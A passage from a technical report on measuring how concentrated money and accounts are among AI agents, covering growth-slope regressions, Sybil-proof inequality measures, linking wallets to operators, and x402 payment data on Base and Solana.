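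At any moment, balances above a certain threshold grow and those below it shrink. When p is 1, the threshold is the average balance of the remaining agents. The threshold rises as agents go bankrupt, so an agent's balance can grow for a long time and still end up below it.

Suppose half the agents start with $99 and the other half with $101, p is 1, and each agent's distance from the average grows by 10% a month, compounded continuously. The Gini starts at 0.005. After 23 months the balances are about $90 and $110, and the Gini is 0.05. After 46 months half the agents are bankrupt, the others have $200 each, and the Gini is 0.5. In Bartolucci and Bauermann's simulations with p at ½, starting differences of about 1% were enough to take the Gini from near 0 to near 1.

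Bankruptcies change the Lorenz curve in a recognisable way. The curve is flat at zero across the bankrupt fraction of agents, then rises to 100% over the rest. The Gini for everyone is therefore

Gini = bankrupt fraction + (1 − bankrupt fraction) × Gini among the remaining agents

If p is 1, balances among the remaining agents usually settle into an exponential distribution, whose Gini is always 0.5. After that, concentration increases only through bankruptcies.

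| Bankrupt agents | Share of the top 10% of all agents | Gini, all agents | Gini, remaining agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A monitor that drops all empty accounts would report a constant Gini of 0.5. It should exclude accounts that never had money, because they inflate the Gini, but keep those that had money and lost it. Empty accounts do not affect the HHI. In the exponential case, the HHI is about 20,000 divided by the number of agents that still have money, so it doubles each time that number halves.

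The Gini approaches 1 gradually if p is below 1 and exponentially if p equals 1. If p is above 1, a vanishing fraction of agents takes everything within a finite time. Resources concentrate even when p is below 1 because every gain here is another agent's loss. An attachment exponent describes only gains, so a value below 1 means that large holders gain more slowly in percentage terms. With p at ½, an agent's percentage growth rises with its size up to four times the threshold, which is also the upper limit of the settled distribution.

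The model fits a fixed pool, such as a rationed compute budget, better than a market where owners keep adding money. Bartolucci and Bauermann also stress that one cannot tell from the model where an advantage comes from.

### Deposits by owners

An owner who runs several agents may well move money to the ones that have done best. Those agents' balances then jump on particular dates, usually after a good period. These jumps can make b positive even if every agent earns the same percentage return.

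In the ten-account example, every account might have earned 5%. Account 1 would then have grown from $120 to $126, and a $25 deposit would have brought it to $151. Account 10 would have earned 60 cents, which its owner would have withdrawn. If deposits and withdrawals also made up the difference in the other accounts, the balances at both dates would be the same as before. The slope b would still be 0.10, but the slope for growth net of deposits would be zero.

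Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, faced the same problem with Norwegian taxpayers, whose assets they could see only once a year. They divided each person's income from wealth by the assets at the start of the year plus half of the net amount added during it, as if all additions arrived in mid-year. For an agent account, this becomes

growth net of deposits = (end balance − start balance − net deposits) ÷ (start balance + ½ × net deposits)

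If an account starts the month with $100, receives a $100 deposit and ends with $210, its raw growth is 110%. Subtracting the deposit from the gain and adding half of it to the starting balance gives growth of $10 ÷ $150, or 6.7%. The correct figure is about 5% if the deposit came on the first day and 10% if it came on the last. A monitor with dated transfers can avoid this error by calculating growth separately between deposits.

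Deposits still put more resources under the control of the agents that receive them, so a monitor should run the regression both with and without deposits. If b is positive only when deposits are included, owners are causing the concentration, and a limit on deposits would slow it. But an owner can disguise a deposit as a customer's payment by routing it through a second wallet, as in the funding loops found on x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for web requests.

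### Price changes

A token's rising price can look like an advantage of size, as revalued assets can in the studies of firms, unless the monitor values the earlier and later balances at the same prices. Account 1 could have gone from $120 to $151 just by keeping half its money in a token that rose by 52%. Growth from a token's price rise appears on the same dates in every account that holds the token.

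The relationship between wealth and returns also reverses when the market falls. Fagereng and colleagues found that returns on financial wealth generally rose with the amount a person had. But in years when the stock market crashed, such as 2008 and 2011, returns fell as wealth increased over at least part of the range, because richer people held more shares. If larger accounts grow faster than small ones in rising markets and slower in falling ones, the cause is probably what they hold rather than their size.

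### Account age

Suppose every account opens with $100 and grows by 10% a month, with no luck and no differences in ability. If accounts open at a steady rate, the Gini coefficient is 0.19 after one year and 0.35 after two, because the oldest accounts have had longer to grow. Comparing accounts of the same age reveals this, because accounts opened in the same month have equal balances.

Age can even produce a Pareto tail. If the number of accounts also grows exponentially, there are many young accounts and progressively fewer old ones. The tail exponent then approaches

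alpha = growth rate of the number of accounts ÷ growth rate of each balance

with both rates in logs. If the number of accounts grows by 12% a month and each balance by 10%, alpha is about 1.19, which is a very heavy tail. Alpha would fall if fewer people opened accounts, although the existing accounts were growing exactly as before.

### Ability or size

Lasting differences in ability are the hardest cause to separate from an advantage to size, because able agents become large. Suppose that agents start with equal balances and monthly luck varies as much as before, but agents' long-run monthly growth rates also differ, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in logs. After a year, the variance of log balances is 1.08 from luck and 0.36 from ability, and the Gini is 0.60 instead of the 0.54 with luck alone. Regressing the second year's growth on log balance at the end of the first gives a slope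 of 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 1.08), or 0.25, even though size has no effect on growth in this example.

Agents keeping the same rank by balance is weak evidence of ability. Under pure luck, the correlation between log balances after one year and after two is 0.71, because past gains stay in the account. Ranking agents by growth is more informative, because under pure luck growth in one year doesn't predict growth in the next. In the ability example, the correlation between the two years' growth is 0.25. But growth would also persist if size were an advantage, since an agent that grows quickly becomes large.

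Wealth ranks can also persist because little money changes hands. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated town with a fixed amount of money, where they earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. The correlation between agents' wealth at the start and end of two simulated weeks was 0.964. Much of this stability arose because the agents spent hardly any of the extra money they received.

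A better comparison is between the same agent at different sizes. If ability explains its growth, it should grow at the same percentage rate with $50 as with $500. Fagereng and colleagues did this for people, using Norwegian tax records for 2004 to 2015. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned an average annual return 18 percentage points higher than those at the 10th. The study then estimated

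return = θ × wealth percentile + person's own constant + year's constant + noise

The person's constant absorbs lasting differences such as financial skill or appetite for risk, so the coefficient θ depends only on how people's returns changed as they moved up or down the wealth ranking. Its value was 0.138 points per percentile, or 11 points for a move from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Roughly 7 of the 18 points therefore came from differences between people and 11 from their position in the ranking.

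A good return also makes a person richer, which could bias θ. Fagereng and colleagues checked for this bias by using each person's earlier changes in rank to predict later ones, and the estimate barely changed.

In another regression, with detailed controls for wealth, investments and debts, adding a constant for each person raised the share of variation in returns explained from 33% to 50%. So some people persistently earned higher returns than others, in ways that their wealth and choice of assets didn't explain.

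The 18-point gap is a poor guide to how much agents' returns might differ, because much of it comes from debt. People at the 10th percentile owed more than they owned, and interest payments lowered their returns. For financial wealth alone, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was only 1.6 points.

Bank deposits give a clearer result because the Norwegian government insured them up to about $260,000, so differences in risk could not explain differences in interest. The same person earned about a quarter of a percentage point more on a balance twice as large, partly because many accounts paid higher rates on larger sums. But some people also consistently earned more than others on balances of the same size, partly by choosing banks that paid more. Agents' returns could differ for similar reasons if trading platforms charge large accounts lower fees and some agents are better at finding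 cheap platforms.

An agent's ability can change suddenly when its operator switches models. In Regmi and colleagues' town, replacing the model changed every measured outcome, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. A monitor should therefore give an account a new constant whenever its model changes.

Even a long record cannot show whether lasting differences or feedback from past success caused concentration without assumptions about how ability and size affect growth. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) prove in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that either could have produced any such record. Their simplest example is an urn with one black and one red ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Early luck makes one colour more likely in later draws, which is a form of rich-get-richer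 growth.

In the alternative, which has no feedback, someone picks a probability p at random between 0 and 1 and then draws black with that probability every time. Both procedures give two blacks in a row with probability ⅓ and black followed by red with probability ⅙, and their probabilities also match for every longer sequence. No statistical test can therefore show which procedure produced a set of sequences. Fagereng and colleagues could separate the two causes only by assuming that each person's lasting advantage is constant.

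### Random grants

An experimenter can test whether money itself affects an agent's growth by giving money to agents chosen by lottery. On average, the winners and losers have the same ability, age, starting assets and kinds of owner, so any later difference in growth comes from the money. The lottery also balances causes that the analyst hasn't thought of, which other methods fail to remove.

Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published four experiments of this kind in 2014. According to Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, they gave donations to 100 of 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, "very helpful" ratings to some of 305 good reviews on Epinions, awards to some of 521 highly productive Wikipedia editors, and a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 petitions on Change.org. A University College London release, *Success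 really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), reports the results.

| Website | Later success | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Received a further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | Rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | Received a further award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | Received at least one further signature | 52% | 66% |

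The average number of later donations on Kickstarter, not counting the experimenters' own, rose from 1.11 to 2.49. The average number of later petition signatures rose from 1.74 to 2.32, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Larger grants added little to the effect of small ones. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects with no initial donor later attracted funding, compared with 74% of those with one donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one and four donors was not statistically significant. On Epinions, four initial ratings also had little more effect than one, as Yong (2014) reports in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*.

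Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, later repeated the petition experiment with 400 petitions of their own, giving each 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures. Not counting people who signed more than one petition, the average number of further signatures rose from 0.47 for petitions given 5 signatures to 0.81 for those given 59. The effect was statistically significant but very small, with about 150 initial signatures needed to attract one more. Petitions given almost 12 times as many initial signatures attracted only 1.7 times as many further ones, which corresponds to an attachment exponent of about 0.2.

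These experiments therefore support "rich get richer" only in the weak sense that early success led to more success. The later gains were much less than proportional to the early success, and feedback of this kind would not by itself make the largest holders' shares grow. Yong quotes Duncan Watts, who studies social networks, cautioning that such websites are simple compared with careers or financial markets. Money may also work differently from signatures, because an agent can invest it.

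### A test market for agents

Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees to each of 20 AI agents chosen at random from the 100 in their simulated town. After 311 time steps, the agents still had 96.7% of the money, and it had neither multiplied nor spread through the town. If agents don't use a grant, an experiment can't show whether having more money helps them earn more, so a test market needs opportunities to invest or trade and agents that take them.

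An experiment could then run as follows:

1. Let several hundred agents, built on several models, trade until their balances and growth rates are known.
2. Group them by model and balance. Within each group, draw lots to decide which agents get nothing, which have their balance doubled and which have it quadrupled.
3. Stop owners from adding or withdrawing money, or record every transfer.
4. Measure growth from just after the grant, at constant prices, and include agents that go bankrupt.

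The growth slope follows directly from the results:

b = difference in average log growth ÷ log of the factor by which the grant multiplied the balance

If the log balances of agents whose money was doubled grow by 0.07 more over a month than those of agents that got nothing, the slope b is 0.07 ÷ 0.69 (the natural log of 2), or 0.10. A slope near zero would mean that money alone gives no advantage, however strongly size and growth are correlated outside the experiment. If agents go bankrupt, the experimenter should compare the groups' total balances instead.

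Larger grants make the effect easier to detect. With monthly noise of 0.3, a true slope of 0.10 and grants given to half the agents, 80% power requires about 590 agents if the grant doubles the balance, 150 if it quadruples it, and 54 if it multiplies it by ten. But a slope measured with very large grants may miss an advantage that stops at some size, so the design includes two grant sizes.

In a closed market, agents with grants may gain at the expense of those without, which exaggerates the difference between them. Running several separate markets, with a different fraction of agents receiving grants in each, would show how large this effect is.

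An experimenter can also run the same agents in several copies of the market, which is impossible with people. If the same agents win in every copy, ability probably explains their success, but if the winners differ, luck must have played a part, perhaps magnified by feedback. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which populations of agents built on 13 language models chose among 48 songs. The Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.45 when agents chose independently, 0.71 with weak social influence and 0.79 with strong influence.

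Without influence, the Gini was only 0.19 among people in the original version of the experiment, so language models apparently agree on favourites much more than people do. In a market where the customers are also agents, a few sellers could therefore take most of the business from the first day, before size had given any of them an advantage.

The lottery should choose operators, not individual accounts. Otherwise an operator with several agents could move a grant from an account that won to one that lost, and the difference between winning and losing accounts would shrink even if money did give its holders an advantage.

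## Accounts, operators and hidden common control

Every statistic in the previous sections is calculated from a list of holders. A holder can be defined as an account, a running agent, all the agents of one operator, or all the agents built on one model. This choice can change the result more than a whole period of faster-than-proportional growth does.

### Four ways to count one holder

Suppose accounts 2 and 3 in the ten-account example, which hold $60 and $40 at date 1, belong to the same operator. Counting them as one holder with $100 raises the Gini coefficient from 0.42 to 0.46 and the HHI from 1,810 to 2,200. A full period of faster-than-proportional growth raised the Gini by the same amount but raised the HHI only to 2,009.

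Now suppose the odd-numbered accounts run on one language model and the even-numbered ones on another.

| One holder is | Holders | Gini | HHI | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an account | 10 | 0.42 | 1,810 | 34.2% |
| an operator (accounts 2 and 3 merged) | 9 | 0.46 | 2,200 | 34.2% |
| a model | 2 | 0.11 | 5,240 | 61.0% |

Counting by model gives the highest HHI and the lowest Gini, all from the same $351.

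The right unit for measuring concentration depends on the question. Accounts matter for security, because a thief who steals one key gets one account's money. Operators matter for market power, because an operator can move all its agents' money together. Models matter for shared mistakes, because agents built on the same model may all make the same bad trade on the same day. A high HHI by model indicates this shared exposure rather than common control, since a developer doesn't spend the money of agents built on its model.

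The running agent is the hardest unit to count, since one agent can use several wallets and several agents can share one. A public register of agents is of limited help. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and gives each agent a transferable identity token. Of the 32,343 agents registered on Ethereum, 48% were registered in batches of up to 182 per transaction, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Only 3% had a valid registration file and a live service behind it. By default, an agent's payment address is its owner's wallet, so a hundred registered agents may share one balance.

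On another blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, the Gini coefficient of agents per wallet was 0.133, compared with 0.733 on Ethereum. The lower figure could mean that the agents have many independent owners, but a single operator who opened a new wallet for every agent would also produce a low figure.

### Why no inequality measure is immune to splitting

A Sybil is a false identity that lets one actor appear as several. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) asked whether any inequality measure could be "Sybil-proof", meaning that its value stays the same however actors split their wealth among Sybils.

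They compared this requirement with the transfer principle, which most economists regard as basic to measuring inequality. If a richer holder gives money to a poorer one, and the gift is at most half the gap between them, measured inequality must fall. Yaish and colleagues prove that no Sybil-proof measure satisfies this principle. A small case shows why:

1. One actor has all the wealth, which is 1. It can present this as two accounts with 0.5 each, or as two accounts with 0.9 and 0.1.
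2. A Sybil-proof measure must give both lists the same value, because the same single actor could be behind either.
3. Moving 0.4 from the larger account to the smaller turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), so the transfer principle requires the first list to have a strictly higher value.

The two requirements contradict each other. The same two lists lead to a contradiction even if a weaker rule replaces the transfer principle: a measure should be zero if and only if all holdings are equal.

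Yaish and colleagues also work out which measures are Sybil-proof. Any list of balances might belong to one actor with many accounts, so a Sybil-proof measure has to give the same value to every list with the same total. It can therefore depend only on total wealth. If it must also be unaffected by the currency unit, as the Gini and HHI are, it has to be a constant. In the ten-account example, a measure of total wealth can show that agents' holdings rose from $351 to $404, but not how the money is divided among them. The total is still useful because it is what most concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

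Splitting money between accounts can raise measured inequality. If two actors have $10 each and one splits its money into $9 and $1, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.30. Yaish and colleagues attribute this to the transfer principle, but that cannot be the full explanation, because the HHI also satisfies the principle and falls from 5,000 to 4,550 in this example. The principle compares only lists of the same length, and splitting makes the list longer. The Gini rises because, in addition to satisfying the principle, it is zero for both two equal holders and three equal holders, whereas the HHI is lower for three.

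The theorem rules out a measure that splitting never changes, but a monitor can still use one that splitting changes in a known direction. Splitting an account always lowers the HHI, and merging accounts always raises it. Splitting also never raises the share of the top k holders and never lowers the Nakamoto coefficient. If every account has only one owner, the HHI by account is therefore a lower bound on the HHI by operator. The Gini gives no such bound, because merging accounts can raise or lower it. Merging accounts 2 and 3 raises it to 0.46, while merging accounts 9 and 10, the two smallest, lowers it to 0.38.

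The bound fails when one account holds many people's money, as an exchange's wallet does. Yaish and colleagues suggest future research on measures that tolerate a limited number of Sybils or give approximate guarantees, but note that the limits such measures would need are hard to estimate in practice.

### Two tokens under different definitions

*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) tests how much these decisions matter, using real records of two Ethereum tokens, LINK and UNI, from March 26 to June 24, 2026. LINK belongs to Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to blockchain programs. UNI gives its holders votes on the rules of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. The table gives the HHI of balances under five definitions of a holder.

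| Who counts as a holder | LINK | UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Every address with a positive balance | 135 | 872 |
| Only addresses that sent or received the token in the 90 days | 135 | 2,336 |
| Every address except the burn address | 135 | 949 |
| Every address except the burn address and the issuer's | 115 | 109 |
| Every address, with those under one owner's label merged | 562 | 962 |

Nobody can spend tokens from a burn address, so tokens sent there are in effect destroyed. Researchers could defend any of the five rows, yet the figures for UNI differ by a factor of 21. UNI looks more than six times as concentrated as LINK in the first row but slightly less concentrated in the fourth. Most of the original gap came from tokens that Uniswap's own contracts held or that someone had burned.

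UNI's value in the second row is so high because only 4% of its holders moved any tokens during the period, and treasury and trading contracts dominate that group. The jump for LINK in the last row comes mainly from seven reserve wallets that each hold about 3% of the supply. They contribute 7 × 3² = 63 points when counted as separate holders and 21² = 441 points when counted as one.

Over the same range of definitions, the Gini changed by less than 0.003. It was already close to its maximum of 1, at 0.990 for LINK and 0.998 for UNI, and a few mergers among hundreds of thousands of addresses barely affect it. Its stability here therefore doesn't make it the more reliable statistic. In a small group, such as the ten accounts or AITRAP's 22 seats, merging a few holders can change the Gini noticeably.

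Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should publish a range and state the definitions behind it. Their checks suggest that a report on concentration should specify:

1. whether it covers all holders or only active ones;
2. which kinds of address it leaves out, such as burn addresses, issuers and exchanges;
3. whether it merges accounts with the same owner, and which dated list of owners it uses;
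4. for payments, whether it calculates a figure for each week and averages them or pools the whole period;
5. whether it credits payments to senders or receivers;
6. whether it adds up repeated payments between the same two addresses.

The choice between senders and receivers hardly mattered for these tokens, but pooling the weeks lowered the HHI of payments for LINK from 421 to 230. Standard network software keeps only the latest payment between two addresses unless it is set to add them up. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, this discarded about 85% of the volume in the busiest part of each network, and correcting it reversed a result in their draft about wealth and network position.

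The date of the owner list matters because such lists change without notice. The public list they used had 29,945 entries on August 5, 2026, and 173 fewer four days later.

A monitor of AI agents also has to decide whether a platform that manages its customers' agent wallets counts as one holder or many. It has to define "active" too, as Lei and Lei's audit of AITRAP shows. AITRAP's asset-based flag counted all 22 seats as alive, but six were dead according to a record of recent activity.

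### Linking accounts to an operator

Merging accounts requires evidence that they belong together. On a blockchain, analysts mostly look for four patterns.

- **A common funder.** A new wallet is empty, so its first money has to come from somewhere. If one wallet sends $50 to each of several hundred new ones, they may all be its owner's.
- **Synchronised timing.** Accounts that one script operates tend to start together. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) uses the times of an address's first funding, first transaction and first participation in a token giveaway.
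- **Circular flows.** Money goes from a funder to a group of wallets, from those to a seller, and from the seller back to the funder.
- **A shared exit.** Exchanges usually give each customer a separate deposit address. *Tutela* (2022), a tool that shows Ethereum users how exposed they are, links wallets that send money to the same one.

Agents weaken most of this evidence. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined payments on the x402 protocol. Analysts developed many of these signals to catch people who fake trading volume, on the assumption that fakers behave more like machines than real traders do. Genuine agents are also machines, and they pay around the clock, at regular intervals and in identical small amounts, because a data service may charge every caller the same tenth of a cent.

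A common funder is even less conclusive evidence of common control. Some companies hold wallets for their customers' agents and fund them all from one treasury, so a thousand customers leave the same funding pattern as one operator with a thousand wallets. Merging these wallets would make them look like one very large holder, even though each customer may decide independently how to spend the money.

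Ling and colleagues find circular flows more telling, because an honest seller has no reason to send its income back to whoever funded its buyers. Even so, they don't claim that each group of linked wallets has a single controller. They take three precautions:

1. They link wallets by a shared funder only if nearly all the funder's payments go to one group of wallets and the seller that this group pays. This excludes exchanges, whose customers spend their money in many places.
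2. They look for a second, independent sign, such as most of the wallets making their first payment on the same day.
3. They report how the result changes if they drop every group that has only the funder as evidence. The share of payments they attribute to linked groups then falls from 85% to 72%.

Measured concentration can change greatly depending on which links are used to group accounts. On x402, merging linked wallets cut the Nakamoto coefficient of payers from 112 to 3.

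### Wrong links and missing links

One false link between two large groups of accounts merges them, because an analyst who links A to B and B to C puts all three together. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) describes how this can happen. One of its rules assumes that all the addresses funding a transaction have one owner, but some software can build a transaction signed by several people. The paper's two rules produced 19.2 million and 18.5 million groups when used separately, and 8.8 million when used together.

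A false link distorts measured concentration more when it joins larger accounts. In the ten-account example, wrongly linking the two largest accounts raises the HHI by 1,169 points, while wrongly linking the two smallest raises it by 25. Analysts who can check only a few links by hand should therefore start with links between the largest holders. Some manual work seems unavoidable, since *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023), which grouped the computers that validate Ethereum's transactions, needed manual adjustments and exceptions even though it had owner labels for many of them.

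Missing links are harder to notice. The airdrop detector found about 92% of the Sybil addresses in its test data, but that figure covers only already identified Sybils. Yaish and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have a true list of owners to check their groups against, and that some cryptographic methods make addresses provably impossible to link. Liu and colleagues had labels for the senders of only about a third of the weekly volume in each token, so they call their merged figures lower bounds. They add that merging an exchange's addresses shows who has custody of the money, not who owns it.

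Missing links can also produce a false trend. Analysts find more links the longer they watch, so concentration by operator will seem to rise even if no resources change hands. Suppose a monitor discovers between the two dates that accounts 2 and 3 share an operator. If it applied that link only at date 2, the apparent increase in HHI would be almost 400 points larger. The monitor should recalculate concentration at every earlier date using the links it knows now.

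### Effects on growth and tails

Splitting money across accounts can completely hide faster-than-proportional growth. Suppose the operator of account 1 had split its $120 evenly across ten accounts, and the money still grew by 26% because the advantage came from the operator's total size. A regression on the resulting 19 accounts gives a growth slope of −0.06 instead of 0.10. Small accounts seem to be catching up because the operator's ten accounts are among the smallest and grow fastest.

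If the advantage belongs to the account, for example because a trading platform charges lower fees on large balances, an operator that splits its holdings across accounts loses the advantage, and the regression should be run by account. If it is unclear whether an advantage belongs to the account or the operator, the regression should be run both ways.

An operator who splits an account between the two dates causes a different error. If account 1 grows to $151 and its operator then moves $75 to a new account, account 1 appears to shrink from $120 to $76. The regression leaves out the new account because it has no starting balance, and the slope falls to −0.11. Adding up each operator's accounts at both dates before calculating growth removes the error, provided the monitor knows that the same operator controls both accounts.

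The effect of account splitting on the tail exponent, alpha, depends on which operators split their money. If every operator divides its money equally among ten accounts, all balances shrink by the same factor and alpha stays the same, but the data look more informative than they are. Detecting a fall in alpha from 1.5 to 1.2 requires 320 tail accounts. Thirty-two such operators would supply that many accounts, but only as much information as 32 separately owned ones.

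Larger operators are likely to have more accounts, which makes the tail look thinner. Suppose the number of accounts is proportional to the operator's total raised to a power θ between 0 and 1, and each operator's accounts are equal. If the totals follow a Pareto distribution, then

alpha by account = (alpha by operator − θ) ÷ (1 − θ)

When θ is ½, an operator with 100 times as much money has ten times as many accounts, each ten times as large. An alpha of 1.5 across operators then becomes 2 across accounts, and the top 1% appear to hold 10% of the money when they actually hold 21.5%. If operators keep every account below a fixed limit, the account data have no heavy tail.

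### Splitting to avoid a monitor

Operators have ordinary reasons to use many accounts, such as separating customers' money, limiting what a thief can take, or protecting privacy. Yaish and colleagues note that Bitcoin.org advises people to use a new address for every payment they receive.

Operators have a further reason to split their holdings across accounts once a measure has consequences. If regulators limited how much one account could hold, the operator of account 1 could comply by opening nine more and dividing its $120 equally among the ten. At date 1, this would lower the HHI from 1,810 to 758 and the Gini from 0.42 to 0.28, and raise the Nakamoto coefficient from 2 to 6, even though the operator would control exactly as much as before.

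Many cryptocurrency projects give free tokens to each account, so professional "airdrop farmers" open large numbers of accounts to collect them, taking care that nobody can link the accounts. Ratings of AI agents attract similar behaviour. ERC-8004 forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get round the rule by using a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as Sybils, depending on the blockchain, and found that faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

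A rule meant to reduce concentration can reward operators for splitting their earnings across accounts. After its first reform, AITRAP taxed each seat's daily earnings at 25% up to 200 credits, 50% on the next 200 and 75% above that. An operator that earned 600 credits in a day with one seat would pay 300 in tax. With three seats earning 200 each, it would pay 150. Taxing each operator's combined earnings would have removed this incentive, though the example doesn't show that anyone on AITRAP split their earnings for this reason.

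Splitting resources across accounts also has disadvantages. A new account lacks the old one's reputation, may pay higher fees, and may be too small for some trades. Operators are therefore most likely to split resources where a large account has little advantage over a small one.

A monitor can publish the HHI both by account and by known operator. If the account figure falls while the operator figure does not, operators are probably spreading money over more accounts. The monitor can also look for balances that cluster just below a limit. The airdrop study found a similar pattern around a minimum, with Sybil addresses typically keeping slightly more than they needed to qualify. Neither check catches an operator whose accounts nobody has linked. Publishing the exact rules for linking accounts makes them easier to evade, but outsiders can't check the results if the rules are secret.

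### What verified identity would add and cost

The direct solution is for platforms to verify who operates each account, as banks do with their customers. A monitor would then know which accounts on a platform share an operator, instead of inferring it from payment patterns, and could tell a custodial company's thousand customers from one operator with a thousand wallets. To add up an operator's money across platforms, the monitor would also need every platform to use the same identifier for that operator.

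Verification would still miss operators who hide behind other people or companies. Yaish and colleagues compare Sybils to the shell companies and trusts that wealthy people use to distance themselves from their assets, even though the financial system already checks identities. Registration is much weaker than verification, because an ERC-8004 token shows that a wallet registered an agent but not who owns the wallet.

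The loss of privacy is especially severe on a public blockchain. Once someone connects a name to an address, anyone can read all the payments that address has made or will make. For a company's agents, those payments might reveal the company's suppliers, prices and plans. However, measuring concentration doesn't require publishing names. Platforms could give a trusted body a code for each operator, and that body could publish only totals and statistics. It would still hold a sensitive database that someone might steal or misuse.

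Checking a sample would expose fewer people. The HHI divided by 10,000 is the chance that two dollars drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same holder. An auditor could draw 500 such pairs from a platform's accounts and verify only the operators behind those accounts. If 22% of the pairs had a common operator, the estimated HHI would be 2,200, with a 95% margin of error of about 360 points. That is precise enough to reveal large-scale splitting, but not to track small monthly changes. When the HHI is very low, the auditor would need a much larger sample because matching pairs are rare.

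## Data on the money and accounts that agents hold

Nearly all public data on agents' money comes from blockchains, and most of that data describes payments. A payment record shows that $5 moved from one address to another, but not how much the payer had. Without balances, a monitor can't calculate how unequally agents hold money or whether large holders' balances grow faster than those of smaller holders.

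### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 so that software could pay for web requests. A payment takes four steps:

1. A program, perhaps an agent, asks a server for something, such as live market data.
2. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The program signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, and sends the request again.
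4. A facilitator, a company that handles such authorisations, checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

Most x402 payments take place on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. Its public ledger shows the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount, the time and the relayer (the address the facilitator used to submit the payment). It does not show what the payer bought, whether the seller delivered it, who controls either address, or whether an agent, an ordinary script or a person signed the payment.

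Nothing on the ledger marks a transfer as an x402 payment, so analysts have to choose which transfers to count. Ling and colleagues compared several rules for identifying these payments on Base from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026.

| Transfers counted | Total value |
|---|---|
| All USDC transfers from any address that ever submitted an authorised payment | $42.3 billion |
| All authorised payments | $772 million |
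| Authorised payments that a known facilitator submitted | $44.1 million |
| The same, without provably fictitious payments | $20.3 million |
| Payments to a recipient with no known link to the payer | $12.8 million |
| Those that also reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue | $187,861 |

Their census uses the third rule. A monitor that used the first would have reported an agent economy almost a thousand times as large.

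Later figures differ in the same way. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion on several blockchains in August 2026. Shops, trading venues and bridges, which move money between blockchains, also use facilitators, and their transfers look the same as an agent's. Base had 53.1% of the payments but only 1.4% of the money, or about 9.7 million payments worth $36 million. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.6 million payments worth $639,049 through known facilitators on Base in the 30 days to early August. The two payment counts for Base are similar, but the values differ by a factor of more than 50, presumably because of a small number of large transfers. A monitor that changed its counting rule between two dates could report a boom or a collapse even if agents' spending had not changed.

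### What the x402 census found

Ling and colleagues also covered Solana, another blockchain. They had to use a looser rule there, so the Solana figures are upper limits.

| | Base | Solana |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 136.7 million | 49.5 million |
| Total value | $44.1 million | $9.0 million |
| Paying addresses | 491,587 | 227,133 |
| Receiving addresses | 116,781 | 23,743 |
| Gini of payments made, by payer | 0.987 | 0.985 |
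| Gini of payments received, by recipient | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Gini of value paid, by payer | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| Nakamoto coefficient of payers | 112 | 271 |
| Nakamoto coefficient of recipients | 3 | 1 |

The Gini coefficients alone don't show that a few rich agents had taken over. About 73% of the payers on Base were active on a single day, and having so many tiny payers would push the Gini close to 1 in almost any payment system. None of the three Ginis measures wealth, either. The Gini for value uses the total each address paid during the 280 days, so a wallet that paid itself $100 a thousand times would count as having paid $100,000.

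Many wallets paid themselves. Ling and colleagues used ledger evidence to sort the Base payments into three categories. They call a payment fictitious if the payer and recipient are the same address, or if both belong to a group of wallets that no money leaves. They call it internal if both belong to a group with strong signs of a link, such as a shared funder, but some money does leave the group. The remaining payments are unattributed and may not be genuine.

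| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. *Opening Bell* (2026), by the digital asset company Copper, found the same episode in public trackers. It attributes 44% of a $52 million total for Base and Solana, or about $23 million, to wallets on Base that paid themselves that month. This is close to the value that Ling and colleagues call fictitious.

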